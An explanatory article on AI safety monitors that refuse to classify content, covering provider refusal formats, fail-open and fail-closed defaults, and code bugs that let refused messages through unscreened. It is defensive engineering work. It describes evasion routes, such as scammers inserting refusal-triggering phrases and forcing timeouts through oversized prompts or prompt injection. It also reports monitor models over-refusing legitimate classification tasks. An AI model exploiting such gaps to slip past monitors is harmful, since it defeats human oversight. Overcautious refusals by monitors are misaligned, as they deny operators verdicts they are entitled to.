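# When an AI Safety Monitor Refuses to Answer: Failing Open, Failing Closed, and Refusal as Evidence

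## What does it mean for a monitoring model to refuse?

An AI safety monitor is a language model or classifier that reads content or another AI system's actions and judges whether they are acceptable. Companies use monitors when there is far more material than people could read. Suppose the buyers and sellers on an online marketplace send each other 100,000 messages a day. The marketplace forwards every message to a hosted language model (one that runs on a provider's servers) and asks whether it is safe or unsafe. About 1% of the messages, or 1,000 a day, are harmful, mostly scams and harassment. One day, a seller threatens to visit a buyer at home unless the buyer takes down a bad review. The marketplace forwards this message like any other, and the model responds that it cannot help with that.

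This answer gives the marketplace no verdict, meaning no usable judgment such as a "safe" or "unsafe" label or a risk score. Its software must still either deliver the message or hold it back. Whoever wrote that software determined which it does, perhaps without thinking about refusals.

Message screening of this kind is one of several jobs that companies give to monitors:

- In message screening, the monitor sorts what people send to each other or to a chatbot.
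- In the review of agents' actions, it reads the commands that an AI agent is about to run, or a log of what the agent did, and flags the dangerous ones.
- In security triage, it reads alerts, suspicious emails and unknown code, and separates attacks from noise.
- In the grading of safety tests, it scores other models' answers to dangerous requests. Researchers usually call a monitor in this role a judge.

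Monitors also differ in design. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, lists the common designs: classifiers fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe (guard models), models that reason over a written policy, and probes, which read the internal activations of the monitored model. A probe outputs a number, so it cannot refuse, but a general-purpose chat model prompted to classify text can still decline as it learned to in training.

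### Why monitors are prone to refuse

*Legilimens* (2024), a paper on content moderation, describes two ways that providers protect chat models. They train the model to reject unsafe prompts, and they put filters around it that block unsafe prompts and responses. A model refusal occurs when the trained model declines in the text it writes, and a filter block occurs when the provider's separate safety system (a provider filter) stops the request or the response. Both mechanisms react to harmful material, which is what a monitor is meant to read. The seller's threat reaches the model with an instruction to classify it, but it is still a threat, and a filter tuned to threats may give little weight to the instruction.

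*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies detoxification, in which a model rewrites hateful text in civil language, and defines two functions of the input x. The content function t(x) equals 1 if the text is toxic. The task function g(x) equals 1 if the instruction itself is inadmissible, for example because it asks the model to endorse hatred. A refusal is correct only when g(x) = 1, whatever the value of t(x). For the marketplace monitor, g(x) is 0 on every call, because asking whether a message is safe is always legitimate, but t(x) is 1 on many of the calls that matter most. A monitor that refuses to assess the threat makes the mistake of basing its refusal on t(x) instead of g(x).

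How often this happens varies widely from model to model. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful posts that combine text and images, told each model in the prompt that it was an expert safety classifier. GPT-5 still refused 261 posts, 22% of the test set, while GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models refused none. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so the 22% is a poor guide to how often today's models refuse. The results are more useful as evidence that a model can refuse even when the prompt states the task's purpose, and that the absence of refusals from a smaller model doesn't mean the larger model in the same family won't refuse.

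Models sometimes refuse to judge even harmless material. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on tasks that included picking which of two passages from a medical corpus on COVID-19 better answered a query. One judge declined a quarter of these items, while another declined none of them when given identical prompts. Early experiments for *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on model safety in African languages, ran into the same difficulty: the safety-first design of many models can make them poor judges of other models' responses, particularly in languages with little training text.

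### Four causes of a missing verdict

The marketplace can end up without a verdict in four ways: a model refusal, a filter block, a technical failure or an unreadable answer. Technical failures include timeouts, rate limits and outages at the provider. An answer is unreadable when the model completes its reply but the marketplace's program cannot turn it into a label, for example because the model wrote several paragraphs instead of the expected single word.

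These failures should be kept apart because only model refusals and filter blocks can carry information about the content. If the provider's service goes down for an hour and traffic is even over the day, about 4,200 messages go without a verdict. About 42 of them are harmful, the same 1% as in any other hour, because the outage has nothing to do with what people wrote. But something in the text usually triggers a refusal, so refused messages may well contain a higher proportion of threats and scams. The remedies also differ, since retrying often fixes a timeout but often fails against a filter that reacts to the same words in the same way.

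When researchers count refusals and technical failures separately, one can far outnumber the other. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked that model, which is now old, to judge 497 memes. They counted 144 content-policy refusals and only 10 answers that their program could not parse. Had they recorded all 154 as errors, they would probably have tried to fix the parser, which caused few of the failures. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* reruns formatting errors and incomplete outputs so that technical faults do not inflate its refusal count.

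Bellibatlu and colleagues draw the separation most explicitly. They classify each call as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. They keep malformed output in the data and count it against the judge, because the judge did complete a response. They exclude refusals from the agreement score and report them separately, reasoning that the provider halted the call before any judgment existed. However, they recognise a refusal only when the provider flags the response as declined, which providers do in different formats. An unflagged model refusal in ordinary prose, like the one the marketplace received, would be counted as malformed output.

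Distinguishing a model refusal from a filter block can be just as hard from outside. Selvanayagam and Kurti received generic apologies and attributed them to filters that act before the model has reasoned about the meme. They may be right, but a model trained to refuse inputs containing certain words or images could produce the same apologies. Where the difference does not matter, it is simpler to call both refusals.

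Some written refusals also have nothing to do with harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" refusals cite matters such as law, privacy or dangerous information, while "cannot" refusals cite a missing skill, missing information or a kind of input the model does not handle. If a buyer writes "see the photo" and a text-only monitor replies that it cannot view images, that refusal is no evidence of a threat.

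Political sensitivity can also trigger refusals. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) give the example of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model that declined a query that was sensitive in a Chinese context but answered one that was sensitive in France. They also describe partial refusals, in which a model voices disapproval and then complies. These are fairly harmless for a monitor, because a reply that deplores the seller's message and then labels it "unsafe" still contains a verdict, provided the program can find it.

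### The monitor's refusal and the monitored model's refusal

In most of the safety literature, "refusal" means refusal by the model being monitored, and it is usually a good outcome. Karne uses the word in this sense in the paper's title. Karne took 647 harmful requests and wrote each in three degrees of bluntness, keeping the intent the same. The target model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 340 of the requests when the wording was indirect and only 12 when it was blunt. Karne then ran seven monitors over the same requests. At a common threshold, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered. Karne objects that catching a request the model would have refused anyway adds nothing.

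When a monitor refuses to judge a harmful request, the monitored model may still answer it, whereas a refusal by the monitored model itself leaves the request unanswered.

A missed detection is another kind of failure, in which the monitor returns a verdict but the verdict is wrong. In Karne's experiment, Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer. The guard model Llama Guard 3 let 321 of these through. Karne shows that better training can improve a monitor's verdicts, but a better classifier doesn't help on calls where the monitor returns no verdict.

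*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports both kinds of refusal. Menezes and colleagues trained a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese and gave it 218 harmful requests, counting refusals as successes. It scored 97.2%. They then had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade the answers of six models on a conversation benchmark. On two of the six safety questions, Claude returned no score, whichever model had written the answer, so the trigger was presumably in the questions. Menezes and colleagues attribute the missing scores to the safety layer of the provider's interface, which makes this a filter block.

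Ambiguity about which model refused is common in agent review and grading. The transcript a judge reads often contains the tested model's own "I can't help with that", and a script that searches the logs for such phrases can easily count the tested model's refusals as the judge's. The marketplace does not have this problem, because people write its messages and there is no monitored model.

### Failing open and failing closed

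When a safeguard stops working, engineers say that it fails open if it lets things through and fails closed if it blocks them. An electric lock on a fire exit fails open, releasing when the power goes out so that nobody is trapped inside. A bank vault fails closed, staying shut when its lock breaks even if the bank's own staff cannot get in. When a monitor gives no verdict, it fails open if content or actions go through anyway, and fails closed if they are stopped. A marketplace that fails open delivers the seller's threat, while one that fails closed holds it back along with every harmless message that the monitor refused to assess.

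In computing, the preference for failing closed goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of its eight design principles is "fail-safe defaults", which it credits to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access unless there is a reason to permit it, rather than allowing access unless there is a reason to exclude someone. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes faults easier to detect. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

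Content monitoring is almost inherently on the wrong side of that distinction. The marketplace delivers messages by default and uses its monitor to pick out the exceptions, which is a mechanism of exclusion. If the monitor gives no answer on some of those exceptions, they will probably be delivered anyway. The buyer who receives the threat may report it, but the marketplace's own records may look normal.

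Failing open has had its own entry in MITRE's public list of software and hardware weaknesses since 2008. The entry, *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely", cites Saltzer and Schroeder and covers products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. MITRE says this usually happens because developers want the product to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down, and that at the least it gives administrators a false sense of security.

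MITRE's example is a network switch, which normally sends data only to the addressee. When its address table overflows, the switch may start broadcasting to everyone, including eavesdroppers, and an attacker can cause the overflow on purpose. Similarly, if messages pass whenever the monitor refuses to assess them, a scammer who learns which phrases provoke a refusal can add one to every scam.

Failing closed also harms users. In the hour-long outage, a marketplace that fails open delivers about 42 harmful messages, while one that fails closed holds up more than 4,100 harmless ones. Some of the held messages may be urgent. If a buyer forwards the seller's threat to the support desk, the message repeats the words that triggered the first refusal, so a strict rule could block the person it was meant to protect. Saltzer and Schroeder count denial of use, in which an intruder keeps legitimate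 users from their information, among the three kinds of security violation. Anyone who can provoke refusals on other people's messages can commit this violation against a system that fails closed.

The safer default therefore depends on what the monitor controls. An agent's command to delete a database can usually wait for a person to review it, but a warning about a break-in in progress cannot. The same mechanism can even need both defaults. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from entering but lets insiders leave in an emergency. Neither default fits offline grading well, because there is nothing to deliver or hold back, only a score to fill in, leave out or report as missing. A system can also avoid both extremes, for instance by sending refused items to a person. Saltzer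 and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A designer who breaks one should review the design and either fix the problem this signals or establish that it is unimportant.

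## How does a provider report a refusal to the program that called the model?

The marketplace can apply a rule for missing verdicts only if its software can detect that a verdict is missing. The software has to detect this from the provider's response, and providers report refusals in different ways. Some return an error, while others return a successful response with a special field. When the model writes the refusal itself, the response often looks like any other answer.

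### The path of a request

To get a verdict, the marketplace's program sends the provider a request over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The request contains the seller's threat and an instruction to label it "safe" or "unsafe". The provider's response starts with a status code. Status 200 means the request succeeded, and codes in the 400s mean the provider rejected it. If the model has run, the response also contains its answer and a field recording why it stopped writing, which some providers call the stop reason and others the finish reason.

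Between request and response there are three stages, and each can leave the marketplace without a verdict:

1. An input filter classifies the prompt. If it blocks the prompt, the model never reads the threat.
2. The model writes its answer, which may be a refusal.
3. An output filter classifies the answer, either during writing or afterwards, and may cut it short or withhold it.

On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service for OpenAI's models, a blocked prompt produces an error with status 400 and the code `content_filter`, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A blocked answer produces status 200, the finish reason `content_filter` and usually no text. If the model itself declines, the program typically receives status 200, an ordinary finish reason and an apology in place of a label.

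Azure's input filter may not take the instruction into account. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 version of the same documentation, the filter checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers often put their instructions in a separate system message, in which case the filter would rate the seller's threat much as if the marketplace had written it.

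Output filters matter less for a monitor that answers in one word, because "unsafe" contains nothing to block. But some monitors also quote the passage that led to their verdict. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists a filter that stops responses containing sensitive personal information, and customers cannot turn it off. If the seller's threat includes the buyer's home address and the monitor repeats the address as evidence, this filter could block the verdict along with the quotation.

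Microsoft is previewing two more checkpoints for AI agents, one for the data an agent is about to send to a tool and one for the content the tool returns. If a monitor uses a tool to look up the seller's earlier messages, something in those messages could therefore prevent it from returning a verdict.

### What each provider returns

In late 2026, the main services report filter blocks as follows. OpenAI and Google each appear twice because their older and newer interfaces use different formats.

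| Service | Block before the model answers | Block during or after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | HTTP 200, `stop_reason` "refusal", empty content | HTTP 200, `stop_reason` "refusal", sometimes with partial text |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | `stop_reason` "refusal", as at Anthropic | `stop_reason` "refusal", as at Anthropic |
| Azure OpenAI | HTTP 400, error code `content_filter` | HTTP 200, `finish_reason` "content_filter" |
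| OpenAI, Chat Completions (older) | Error with a code such as `invalid_prompt` | `finish_reason` "content_filter" |
| OpenAI, Responses (newer) | Error with a code such as `invalid_prompt` or `cyber_policy` | `incomplete_details.reason` "content_filter" |
| Google Gemini, generateContent (older) | HTTP 200, reason in `promptFeedback.blockReason` | HTTP 200, `finishReason` such as "SAFETY" or "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", content removed |
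| Google Gemini, Interactions (newer) | HTTP 400, code `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist` | HTTP 400, code `safety` |

The most important difference between providers is whether they report a refusal as a success or an error. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a refusal as a normal response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic also marks a refused request as "succeeded" in a batch, where a customer submits many requests as one job, as a researcher grading safety tests might. A blocked prompt on Azure is much harder to overlook because it returns a 400 error. In Microsoft's guide for its .NET programming platform, this error raises an exception, which stops the program unless its developer has written code to handle it.

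Google's two interfaces report refusals differently. The older one returns status 200 for a blocked request and puts the reason in the body, according to a 2024 answer on Google's developer forum under the title *FinishReason*. The newer one returns a 400 error, according to Google's *Safety settings*, and Google's *Gemini Interactions API* recommends it for all new projects. A marketplace that switches interfaces has to rewrite the code that detects refusals, even if it keeps the same model.

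On Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, the format of a refusal depends partly on the model. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* shows a refused Claude request in Anthropic's own format. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, distinguishes three reasons for stopping: `refusal` when a streaming classifier intervenes, `guardrailIntervened` when a guardrail policy stops the model, and `contentFiltered` when other safety mechanisms do. The distinction helps a monitor's operator, who may be able to change a guardrail policy but not the model developer's classifiers.

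Even a clearly marked block may not show whether the input or the response caused it. Google's `safety` code covers both. In a thread on Microsoft's community site, a developer describes a research agent on Azure whose responses sometimes ended as "incomplete" because of the content filter. The developer could find no way to tell whether the prompt or the output had triggered the filter, and the same file and topic often went through.

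These codes do not always indicate harmful content. On the older Gemini interface, `OTHER` covers every reason without its own code, and Google notes in its description that the interface does not support every language. OpenAI's `invalid_prompt` error can also mislead. *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the error message, which states that the prompt may violate OpenAI's usage policy. But OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records a surge in these errors on 29 July. OpenAI applied a fix and reported full recovery 85 minutes after its first notice. A fault in the service probably caused the surge, rather than a sudden change in what people wrote.

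Some blocks come with more detail. Azure's 400 error can include a severity rating for each category, such as "medium" for violence, and Google's older interface can return scores for both probability and severity. The marketplace then has the filter's rough assessment of the message, but no verdict from the model. The detail can also show that none of the standard categories triggered the block. Another developer in the *content filter* threads had added a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting to a custom blocklist. When only that blocklist matched a prompt, Azure returned the usual 400 error but rated the prompt "safe" for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

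### Anthropic's refusal categories

Anthropic's refusals include an object called `stop_details`, which contains a category and a short explanation for people to read. There are five named categories:

- `cyber`: the request could enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development.
- `bio`: it could enable biological harm, for example through dangerous laboratory methods.
- `frontier_llm`: it could help someone develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
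- `reasoning_extraction`: it asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer.
- `general_harms`: it falls under another part of Anthropic's usage policy.

The category can also be null, meaning the refusal fits none of the five. Anthropic advises checking for the refusal itself rather than for a category, because null is a normal value. For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, it also warns that harmless work can trigger a refusal. A security team that submits suspicious code for triage should expect some `cyber` refusals. The seller's threat would presumably count as `general_harms`.

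A `reasoning_extraction` refusal usually comes from the monitor's instructions, not the message. Developers often ask a monitor to reason before it gives a label, hoping for a better verdict and a record of how the monitor reached it. Anthropic's list of triggers includes two common ways of doing this: a scratchpad that the model fills in before it answers, and a "reasoning" field in the output. If the marketplace adds such a field, it could lose verdicts on ordinary messages about delivery times. Anthropic advises changing the prompt, for instance to ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind the result.

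Programs that use Anthropic's service for hosted agents need a slightly different check. *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a refused turn in this service can have the stop reason "end_turn", which normally marks a completed answer, and that `stop_details` can be null. A program should treat the turn as refused if either the stop reason or `stop_details` contains "refusal".

### Refusals in the middle of an answer

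Many programs stream answers, receiving the text in pieces as the model writes it, so an output filter may intervene after some of the text has arrived. Anthropic gives the example of a response that contains a short greeting and then ends with the stop reason "refusal". When a filter intervenes on Azure, the last piece of the stream contains the finish reason `content_filter`. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the `cyber_policy` error can arrive among the other streaming events for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain.

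Anthropic instructs developers to discard any partial output. If the monitor explains its thinking before giving a label, the filter might cut it off after "This would be safe if the seller were only arranging a delivery". A program that searches the text for "safe" or "unsafe" would then find "safe" and deliver the threat.

There is less reason to discard partial output if the monitor gives its label first, because a complete "unsafe" may have arrived before the interruption. But Anthropic's instruction makes no exception for this, and a single rule is easier to apply correctly. Partial output can also occur without streaming. Azure occasionally returns part of a long answer in an ordinary response, and OpenAI warns that a content filter can leave structured output unfinished.

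A refusal can also look like a slow connection. When OpenAI suspects that a user is violating its policies, it may delay a streamed answer while it runs more checks. If the checks fail, no text ever appears. A monitoring program with a ten-second limit might log the refusal as a timeout.

Some monitors keep a running conversation with the model, for example to follow a dispute between a buyer and a seller message by message. After a refusal, Anthropic requires the developer to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. If one threat stays in the history, the marketplace could get no verdict on any of the harmless messages that follow.

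### Refusals written as ordinary text

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of refusal by format. Its classifiers produce the stop reason "refusal", failed input checks produce 400 errors, and refusals by the model itself arrive as standard text. The marketplace's original response, in which the model wrote that it could not help, is the last kind. The status code shows success and the text is not empty, so the program can detect the refusal only from what the text means.

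OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature is a partial remedy. It makes a model's answer follow a format that the developer defines, such as a single field containing "safe" or "unsafe". A refusal may not fit that format, so OpenAI returns it in a separate `refusal` field or, in its newer interface, as a separate type of output. A program can then detect the refusal without interpreting prose.

But a null `refusal` field doesn't guarantee a real answer. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer tested prompts that the model would not follow. The model wrote its apology inside the requested format, and the `refusal` field stayed null. When the format allowed only a whole number, the model returned 0. If a monitor behaved the same way when asked only for a risk score from 0 to 100, its refusal would look like the lowest risk. Adding a "cannot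 assess" option to the format might help by giving the model a valid way to decline.

Turning off the provider's filters does not prevent refusals of this kind. Yoshioka (2025) disabled the filters on an Azure deployment and still received replies such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", with the status "incomplete". A moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site attributed these replies to the model's own behaviour.

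### Blocks that depend on earlier requests

A provider may also reject a request because of what the customer sent before. OpenAI monitors its models with the strongest cybersecurity abilities and can temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Further requests then fail with the `cyber_policy` error. If the customer does not attach a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may revoke access for the whole organisation. Under a similar system for GPT-5, an organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests gets a warning email and can eventually lose access to the model.

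Monitors are especially exposed to such rules. A security team that forwards every suspected piece of malware may seem to the provider to be unusually interested in malware. Once the team loses access, the monitor returns no verdicts, and an error on a particular item is not evidence about that item. Including user identifiers limits the damage, because OpenAI can then restrict only the user whose material caused the problem.

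OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a related system that checks whether an AI agent is interpreting its instructions properly before it takes an action such as deleting data. A blocked request fails with status 403 and the code `misalignment_policy_violation`, and the error can also arrive after output has begun. These checks do not cover requests through the older Chat Completions interface, and they would affect a safety monitor only if it worked as an agent itself.

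### Which filters a customer can adjust

Microsoft says that Azure's default filter blocks prompts and answers with content it rates medium or high in severity. Customers can make the filter stricter, or loosen it to block only high-severity content. They need Microsoft's approval to turn it off or to receive its ratings without any blocking. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, without this approval the default filter still applies underneath any custom one.

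Loosening the filter helps a monitor least with the worst messages. If the marketplace blocks only high-severity prompts, a threat that Azure rates medium reaches the model, but a graphic death threat probably does not. The marketplace therefore has a good reason to apply for approval.

Google does nearly the reverse. Its adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. It also has protections that no customer can change. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples. The seller's threat would probably reach a current Gemini model without any change to the settings. A message containing child abuse material would not, even if the customer had a good reason for screening it.

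Anthropic lists its streaming refusals as "always on" and sets the safeguards separately for each model and policy area. A customer can therefore change the filtering by choosing another model, and Anthropic can make that switch automatically after a refusal. OpenAI relaxes some restrictions through approval programmes such as Trusted Access for Cyber, which has a tier called Daybreak Blue and a more specialised one, Daybreak Red, that requires separate approval. Each response through the newer interface records which tier applied, so a security team can check whether its monitor is running with the access it was granted.

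### When the provider's filter fails to run

Azure's content filter fails open. Microsoft states that if the filter is down or takes too long, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has status 200 and an ordinary finish reason. The only sign of the failure is an error in the `content_filter_results` object, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

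This failure may help the marketplace's monitor, because the model can return a verdict that the filter would have withheld. But the marketplace could also get a verdict on one message and none on an identical message an hour later. The failure is more serious for a company that relies on Azure's filter as its only check on a chatbot, because users would see unfiltered replies. By contrast, OpenAI recommends that developers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions have each action reviewed beforehand and fail closed when no review is available.

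Microsoft advises developers to check every response for the error object, but the object's name has varied. The 2024 documentation calls it `content_filter_result`, while the current version uses the plural, `content_filter_results`. The developer with the Cantonese blocklist posted a response from January 2025 that contained both, with the error in the singular object and nothing in the plural one. A program that followed the current documentation would have missed the error, although Azure had not filtered the response.

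## How does a refusal become an unnoticed pass?

The marketplace may receive a clear sign that its monitor refused and still deliver the seller's threat, because its own code treats the refusal as if the monitor had found nothing wrong. The mistake is usually only a line or two of code. This is a silent bypass, in which a message goes out unchecked and nobody at the marketplace finds out.

### Five coding errors

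In the pseudocode below, `deliver(message)` forwards a message and `hold(message)` keeps it back. `no_verdict(message)` logs the problem and then applies the marketplace's rule for messages without a verdict, which could be to deliver them. The fixes therefore make the program detect a missing verdict without forcing the marketplace to fail closed.

Suppose the marketplace asks its monitor to list anything unsafe in a message, so that a harmless message should produce an empty answer:

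```
reply = ask_monitor(message)
if reply.status != 200:
    no_verdict(message)
elif reply.text == "":
    deliver(message)          # nothing unsafe found
else:
    hold(message)
```

The developer planned for failures, but only for those that arrive as HTTP errors. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks the threat, the response can have status 200 and no text, which this program takes for a clean result. One extra line before the test for empty text fixes it:

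```
elif reply.stop_reason != "end_turn": no_verdict(message)
```

Testing for `end_turn`, the normal value, is safer than testing for "refusal", because it also catches answers that stopped early for other reasons. A participant in *Azure OpenAI API return KeyError*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives similar advice for Azure, where the normal value is "stop". The developer who received the advice then found that it missed a case in which Azure blocked the prompt itself and returned an error. An error has no finish reason to inspect, so a program needs to check for errors as well as for the normal value.

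If the monitor answers in words, the program has to find the label in the text. A developer who expects some wordy answers might search for the one label that requires action:

```
if "unsafe" in reply.text.lower():
    hold(message)
else:
    deliver(message)
```

"I can't help with that" does not contain "unsafe", so the threat goes through. To fix this, the program should deliver only on an explicit "safe", which means replacing the last two lines:

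```
elif reply.text.strip().lower() == "safe": deliver(message)
else: no_verdict(message)
```

*LLM guardrails*, from the API-management company Cloud APIM, tells operators to have the model answer "true" for acceptable content and "false" otherwise. The software passes content only if the answer begins with "true", so it denies the content when the model apologizes instead of answering.

Exceptions cause a different problem. In the next example, `get_verdict` returns "safe" or "unsafe", and raises an exception if it can do neither:

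```
try:
    if get_verdict(message) == "unsafe":
        return hold(message)
except Exception as error:
    print(error)
deliver(message)
```

If Azure blocks the prompt, the handler prints the 400 error and the program continues to the last line, which delivers the threat. Adding `return no_verdict(message)` after `print(error)` fixes this. Microsoft's sample program for Azure's filter can encourage the mistake, because it catches every exception and prints its message. That is reasonable in a demonstration, which has nothing to deliver, but a developer could easily copy the pattern into one that delivers messages.

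A monitor that returns a risk score from 0 to 100 can fail in much the same way:

```
risk = reply.get("risk", 0)
save(message, risk)
if risk < 50: deliver(message)
else: hold(message)
```

The first line reads the score and substitutes 0 if there isn't one. Developers write such defaults to stop programs from crashing on incomplete data. Here, a refusal gives the threat the lowest possible risk. The program should check for the score before reading it:

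```
if "risk" not in reply: return no_verdict(message)
```

This error also corrupts the marketplace's records. If the buyer complains a week later, staff will look up the message and find a risk of 0, as if the monitor had scored the threat as harmless. A database column that defaults to 0 can create the same false record even when the program is correct.

Finally, a program may limit how long users wait. The marketplace might run these lines every second on each message in a queue:

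```
if message.verdict == "unsafe":  hold(message)
elif message.verdict == "safe":  deliver(message)
elif message.age > 10:           deliver(message)    # seconds
```

The last line lets a message through after ten seconds without a verdict, so that conversations can continue when the provider is slow. But a message the monitor refuses to judge also has no verdict. If the program keeps retrying it, the ten seconds run out and the threat goes through. The corrected line is `elif message.age > 10: no_verdict(message)`.

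Attackers can also exploit a time limit. The maintainers of an open-source guardrail from penserai warn that a timeout can be forced by an oversized prompt or by a prompt injection (text that tries to give the model new instructions) that sets off a long chain of reasoning. A scammer could use either method in a message.

All five programs would pass a basic test with one friendly message and one ordinary insult, because the monitor returns a verdict on both. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends triggering a timeout or server error in the safety service during a chat and confirming that the application sends nothing unscreened. A developer could also test refusals by feeding the program fake responses in each of the provider's refusal formats, plus an apology in ordinary prose.

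### What guardrail software does by default

A company may use guardrail software instead of writing this code itself. The software calls the monitor, interprets the answer, and blocks or passes the content. Its default setting determines what happens to a refusal, unless the company changes it.

LiteLLM, a gateway between a company's programs and its model providers, includes a guardrail in which a model scores requests or responses from 0 to 100. According to LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the guardrail fails open if the call to the judge fails or the verdict cannot be parsed. LiteLLM then logs a warning, records the status `guardrail_failed_to_respond` and returns the response. A refusal in ordinary prose cannot be parsed as a verdict, so it would presumably have the same result. The guardrail also turns off retries and fallbacks for the judge, so a single refusal would be enough to let a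 response through.

The guardrail's `on_failure` setting, which is "block" by default, applies when content scores below the judge's threshold. It is easy to misread as applying when the judge itself fails, but LiteLLM lists no setting that makes the guardrail block in that case.

Other products have different defaults. The table covers LiteLLM's judge, OpenAI Guardrails (OpenAI's *Quickstart*), NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA's *Content Safety*), Model Armor (Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*), and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*). It also includes a ready-made Bedrock policy from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting applications.

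| Software | Default when the check fails | Setting that changes it | Does a refusal count as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM LLM-as-a-Judge | Passes the content and logs a warning | None listed | Yes, if the call fails or the verdict is unreadable |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Passes the content | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` | Not specified |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Typically treats an empty answer as unsafe | The operator's choice of parser | Depends on the parser and the type of refusal |
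| Google Cloud Model Armor, with Gemini | Skips the check and continues | None listed | Not specified |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails, called directly | Returns an error to the calling program | None in the request; the caller's code decides | Not specified |
| MuleSoft policy for Bedrock Guardrails | Rejects the request with HTTP 503 | "Fail Open" | Not specified |

OpenAI confusingly calls its default mode "Fail-Safe", though it lets content through when a check hits an error, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" deny access. The stricter mode is "Fail-Secure". In the default mode, a check that hits an error returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as a check that finds no violation. OpenAI's example of such an error is an invalid model name, so a typo in a configuration file could disable a check on every message. A similar library from Mend also continues by default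 but adds `execution_failed=True` to the result, so a program can distinguish an error from a clean check.

In NeMo Guardrails, whether a refusal passes unnoticed depends largely on the parser. In NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, the parser for one reasoning model returns "harmful" if it cannot read the answer. A more general parser, `is_content_safe`, looks for keywords. It treats "unsafe" or "yes" as unsafe and "safe" or "no" as safe. These rules suit prompts like one in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, where the model is supposed to answer "no" to allow harmless input. But a model might also refuse with "No, I can't help with that", which the parser could classify as safe. If the parser matches parts of words, even "I cannot help with that" would pass, because "cannot" contains "no". NVIDIA does not specify whether it matches parts of words, or what it returns when it finds none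 of the keywords.

Reasoning models can also return an empty answer. They write out their reasoning before the verdict, and the reasoning can use up the token limit (1,024 by default in NeMo Guardrails) before they reach it. The software then logs a warning and sends the empty text to the parser, which results in a block. This block is unrelated to the content, and raising the limit prevents it.

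Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for Gemini models. Google Cloud skips this screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or does not operate in the region, and acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened content. In blocking mode, permission and quota problems still produce errors. However, the command that turns on Model Armor for a whole project starts it in "inspect only" mode, so it detects violations without blocking them unless the operator changes the mode.

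A skipped check can look the same as one that found nothing. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, warns that a successful response with no block signal does not prove that screening ran. It recommends turning on Google's logs and tracking skipped checks separately. A program that calls Model Armor directly also receives each filter's execution state, and the guide advises treating partial, failed and skipped checks as indeterminate.

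The same service can have opposite defaults depending on which software calls it. When LiteLLM calls Google's Model Armor filter, an error blocks the request unless the operator sets `fail_on_error` to false. By default, LiteLLM fails closed with Model Armor but open with its own judge, so it is risky to assume that one default applies to a whole product.

Another LiteLLM option, `disable_exception_on_block`, can hide a successful detection. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, a blocked request normally returns a 400 error, but with this option on, it returns status 200 and the finish reason "content_filter". A program that checks only for HTTP errors would miss content the guardrail had caught.

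Smaller projects also use different defaults. AgentSea, an open-source library, allows content if the provider returns an error, while penserai's guardrail blocks it. GDP Labs marks content unsafe if a checking engine raises an exception but treats empty content as safe. The rule for empty content is sensible when a message is truly empty, but a message containing only a photo might also reach a text checker as an empty string and be marked safe.

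### Documented cases

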